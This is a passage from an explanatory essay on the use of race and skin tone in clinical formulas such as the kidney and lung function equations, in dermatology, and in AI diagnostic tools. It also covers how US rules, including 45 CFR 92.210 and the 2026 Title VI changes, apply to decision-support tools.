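The old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were, but deleting its race multiplier would have caused a larger error in the opposite direction. The 2021 equation spreads the error across Black patients and other patients. Some Black patients may now miss out on a drug, or on donating a kidney, because their kidneys look worse than they are, while kidney disease in other patients may go unnoticed for longer. Defenders of using race in formulas can fairly object to this. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the errors in both groups without using race, so it is better than either equation based on creatinine alone.

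Removing race from the kidney equation helped Black patients waiting for transplants. The American transplant network ordered hospitals to correct past waiting times, and by early 2024 more than 14,000 Black candidates had moved up the list by an average of about two years. This was a decision about scarce organs, where Coots and colleagues would expect race to matter most. In their statin example, though, using race gave Black patients higher priority, while in the kidney equation it gave them lower priority. Whether a race adjustment helps a group depends on the formula, so a rule to always use race or never use it will sometimes be wrong.

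Lung function tests have also been adjusted for race. A patient blows into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would manage. In older equations, the expected volume was roughly 10 to 15% lower for Black patients than for White patients. Suppose two patients both blow 2.4 litres, and the expected volume is 3.6 litres for the White patient and 15% less for the Black patient. The White patient has reached 67% of the expected volume and the Black patient 78%, so the same result looks healthier in the Black patient.

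In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using one lung function equation for people of all races. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this change would raise the number of Black Americans classified as having one broad type of breathing impairment by 141% and lower the number of White Americans so classified by 69%. Disability payments would rise by more than a billion dollars a year for Black veterans and fall by about half a billion for White veterans. However, the old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, illness and death.

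Part of the gap in lung volume comes from body proportions, and part probably from poverty, smoke and polluted air. Treating a smaller volume as normal for Black patients hides damage if polluted air caused it. But if the cause is a shorter trunk, the single equation makes some healthy Black people look ill. They can then be turned down for a job as a firefighter, or refused lung cancer surgery because a surgeon thinks their lungs couldn't withstand it. The equations predict illness about equally well, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between them, and much depends on how a hospital or employer uses the result.

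Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend replacing race-based medicine with a "race-aware" approach that takes account of racism and living conditions. Coots and colleagues use "race-aware" for any formula that includes race as an input, which is nearly the opposite. People who support race-aware medicine may therefore disagree about whether a formula should include a patient's race.

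### Skin tone as context for reading colour

Doctors also use skin tone to interpret what they see. A doctor who ignored it would miss inflammation that looks brown or violet on dark skin. In Bayes' rule, this use of skin tone changes the likelihood ratio, while using it as a hint about which disease is likely changes the odds before the finding. The diagnosis depends on skin tone in both cases, so someone who thinks that such dependence is wrong in itself would have to object to both.

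In practice, however, using skin tone as context differs greatly from using race to estimate a base rate. Melanin absorbs light the same way everywhere, so what a doctor learns about faint redness in one clinic holds in another. Base rates can change between clinics, as Grace's did when she walked into the dermatologist's office. Context also needs only the colour of the skin around the rash, which the doctor can see, and no racial category. A doctor unsure about redness can feel for warmth and swelling, but one who thinks the disease is rare in patients like this one may not look any further.

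The distinction between context and base rates is less clear for dark bands on the nails, which are common in healthy dark-skinned people. Knowing this is context, since it tells the doctor that a band is weak evidence of melanoma in such a patient. But like a low base rate, it is also a fact about a group that makes the doctor less worried and can delay the diagnosis of a real nail melanoma. The difference is therefore one of degree, in that knowledge about appearance usually applies better across clinics and is easier to check in the individual patient.

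The argument from context supports using skin tone but gives very little support for using recorded race. A photograph already shows the skin, and a chest X-ray has no skin colour to interpret. Average anatomy may differ between groups, as with optic disc size in the glaucoma example, but an eye doctor can measure the disc.

*A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that some sensitive attributes are too relevant to diagnosis to hide from a model, and that developers should reconsider the list of these attributes for each application. This is sensible, and it means that models in the same clinic may need different information. A dermatology model's images should include the skin around a rash. If the model also adjusts the odds of melanoma for skin tone, it should use rates from patients like those it will be used on. The case for giving an X-ray model a patient's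 recorded race is weak.

### The US rule on decision tools

American law takes a cautious position between the two sides. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Under it, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule in 2024 about the tools that doctors use to make decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), lists it as 45 CFR 92.210. It has three parts:

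- Hospitals and other covered providers must not discriminate through the use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables or factors that measure race, colour, sex, age or another protected trait.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Providers had to comply with the Section 1557 rule from May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025). The rule doesn't ban race as an input, so a hospital may keep a formula that uses race if the hospital takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination.

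The duty to identify tools is easier to apply to the old kidney equation, which takes race as an input, than to a chest X-ray classifier, which doesn't ask for race but may encode it and rely on it. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out that the rule didn't directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in healthcare AI. The general ban on discrimination still covers an image model, but a hospital may have no reason to look for the problem. Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021) warned that radiologists often don't know a patient's race, so they couldn't notice if a model's errors depended on it. A dermatology tool that asks for the patient's skin type probably falls under the duty, since the rule lists colour. It is less clear what a hospital must do about a chatbot when a doctor types "65-year-old Black man" into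 it.

A hospital also has to know a tool's inputs. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from ONC, the federal health IT office, would have removed the "model card" requirement, under which certified record systems have to disclose such details about their AI tools. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final version, published in October 2026, was much narrower, so the requirement may have survived.

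Section 92.210 was still in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against discrimination based on race and colour.

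A month later, on July 23, 2026, HHS narrowed its regulations under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The regulations had long covered practices that have unequal effects without any intent to discriminate. They no longer do, though HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Its civil rights director said the department would not press doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

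LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it doesn't repeal 92.210. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and a hospital whose model misses more disease in Black patients could now argue that this is discrimination only if somebody intended it. That would leave 92.210 weakest against unintended bias, the most common kind in image models.

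The July rule also makes it legally riskier to correct such a bias openly. It removed a provision that let funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they were underserving. A hospital that set a lower biopsy threshold for Black patients, because its model underestimates their risk, might have to defend itself against a claim of intentional discrimination. Correcting the scores for skin tone or retraining the model on more images of dark skin would probably be safer, but no court has ruled on either.
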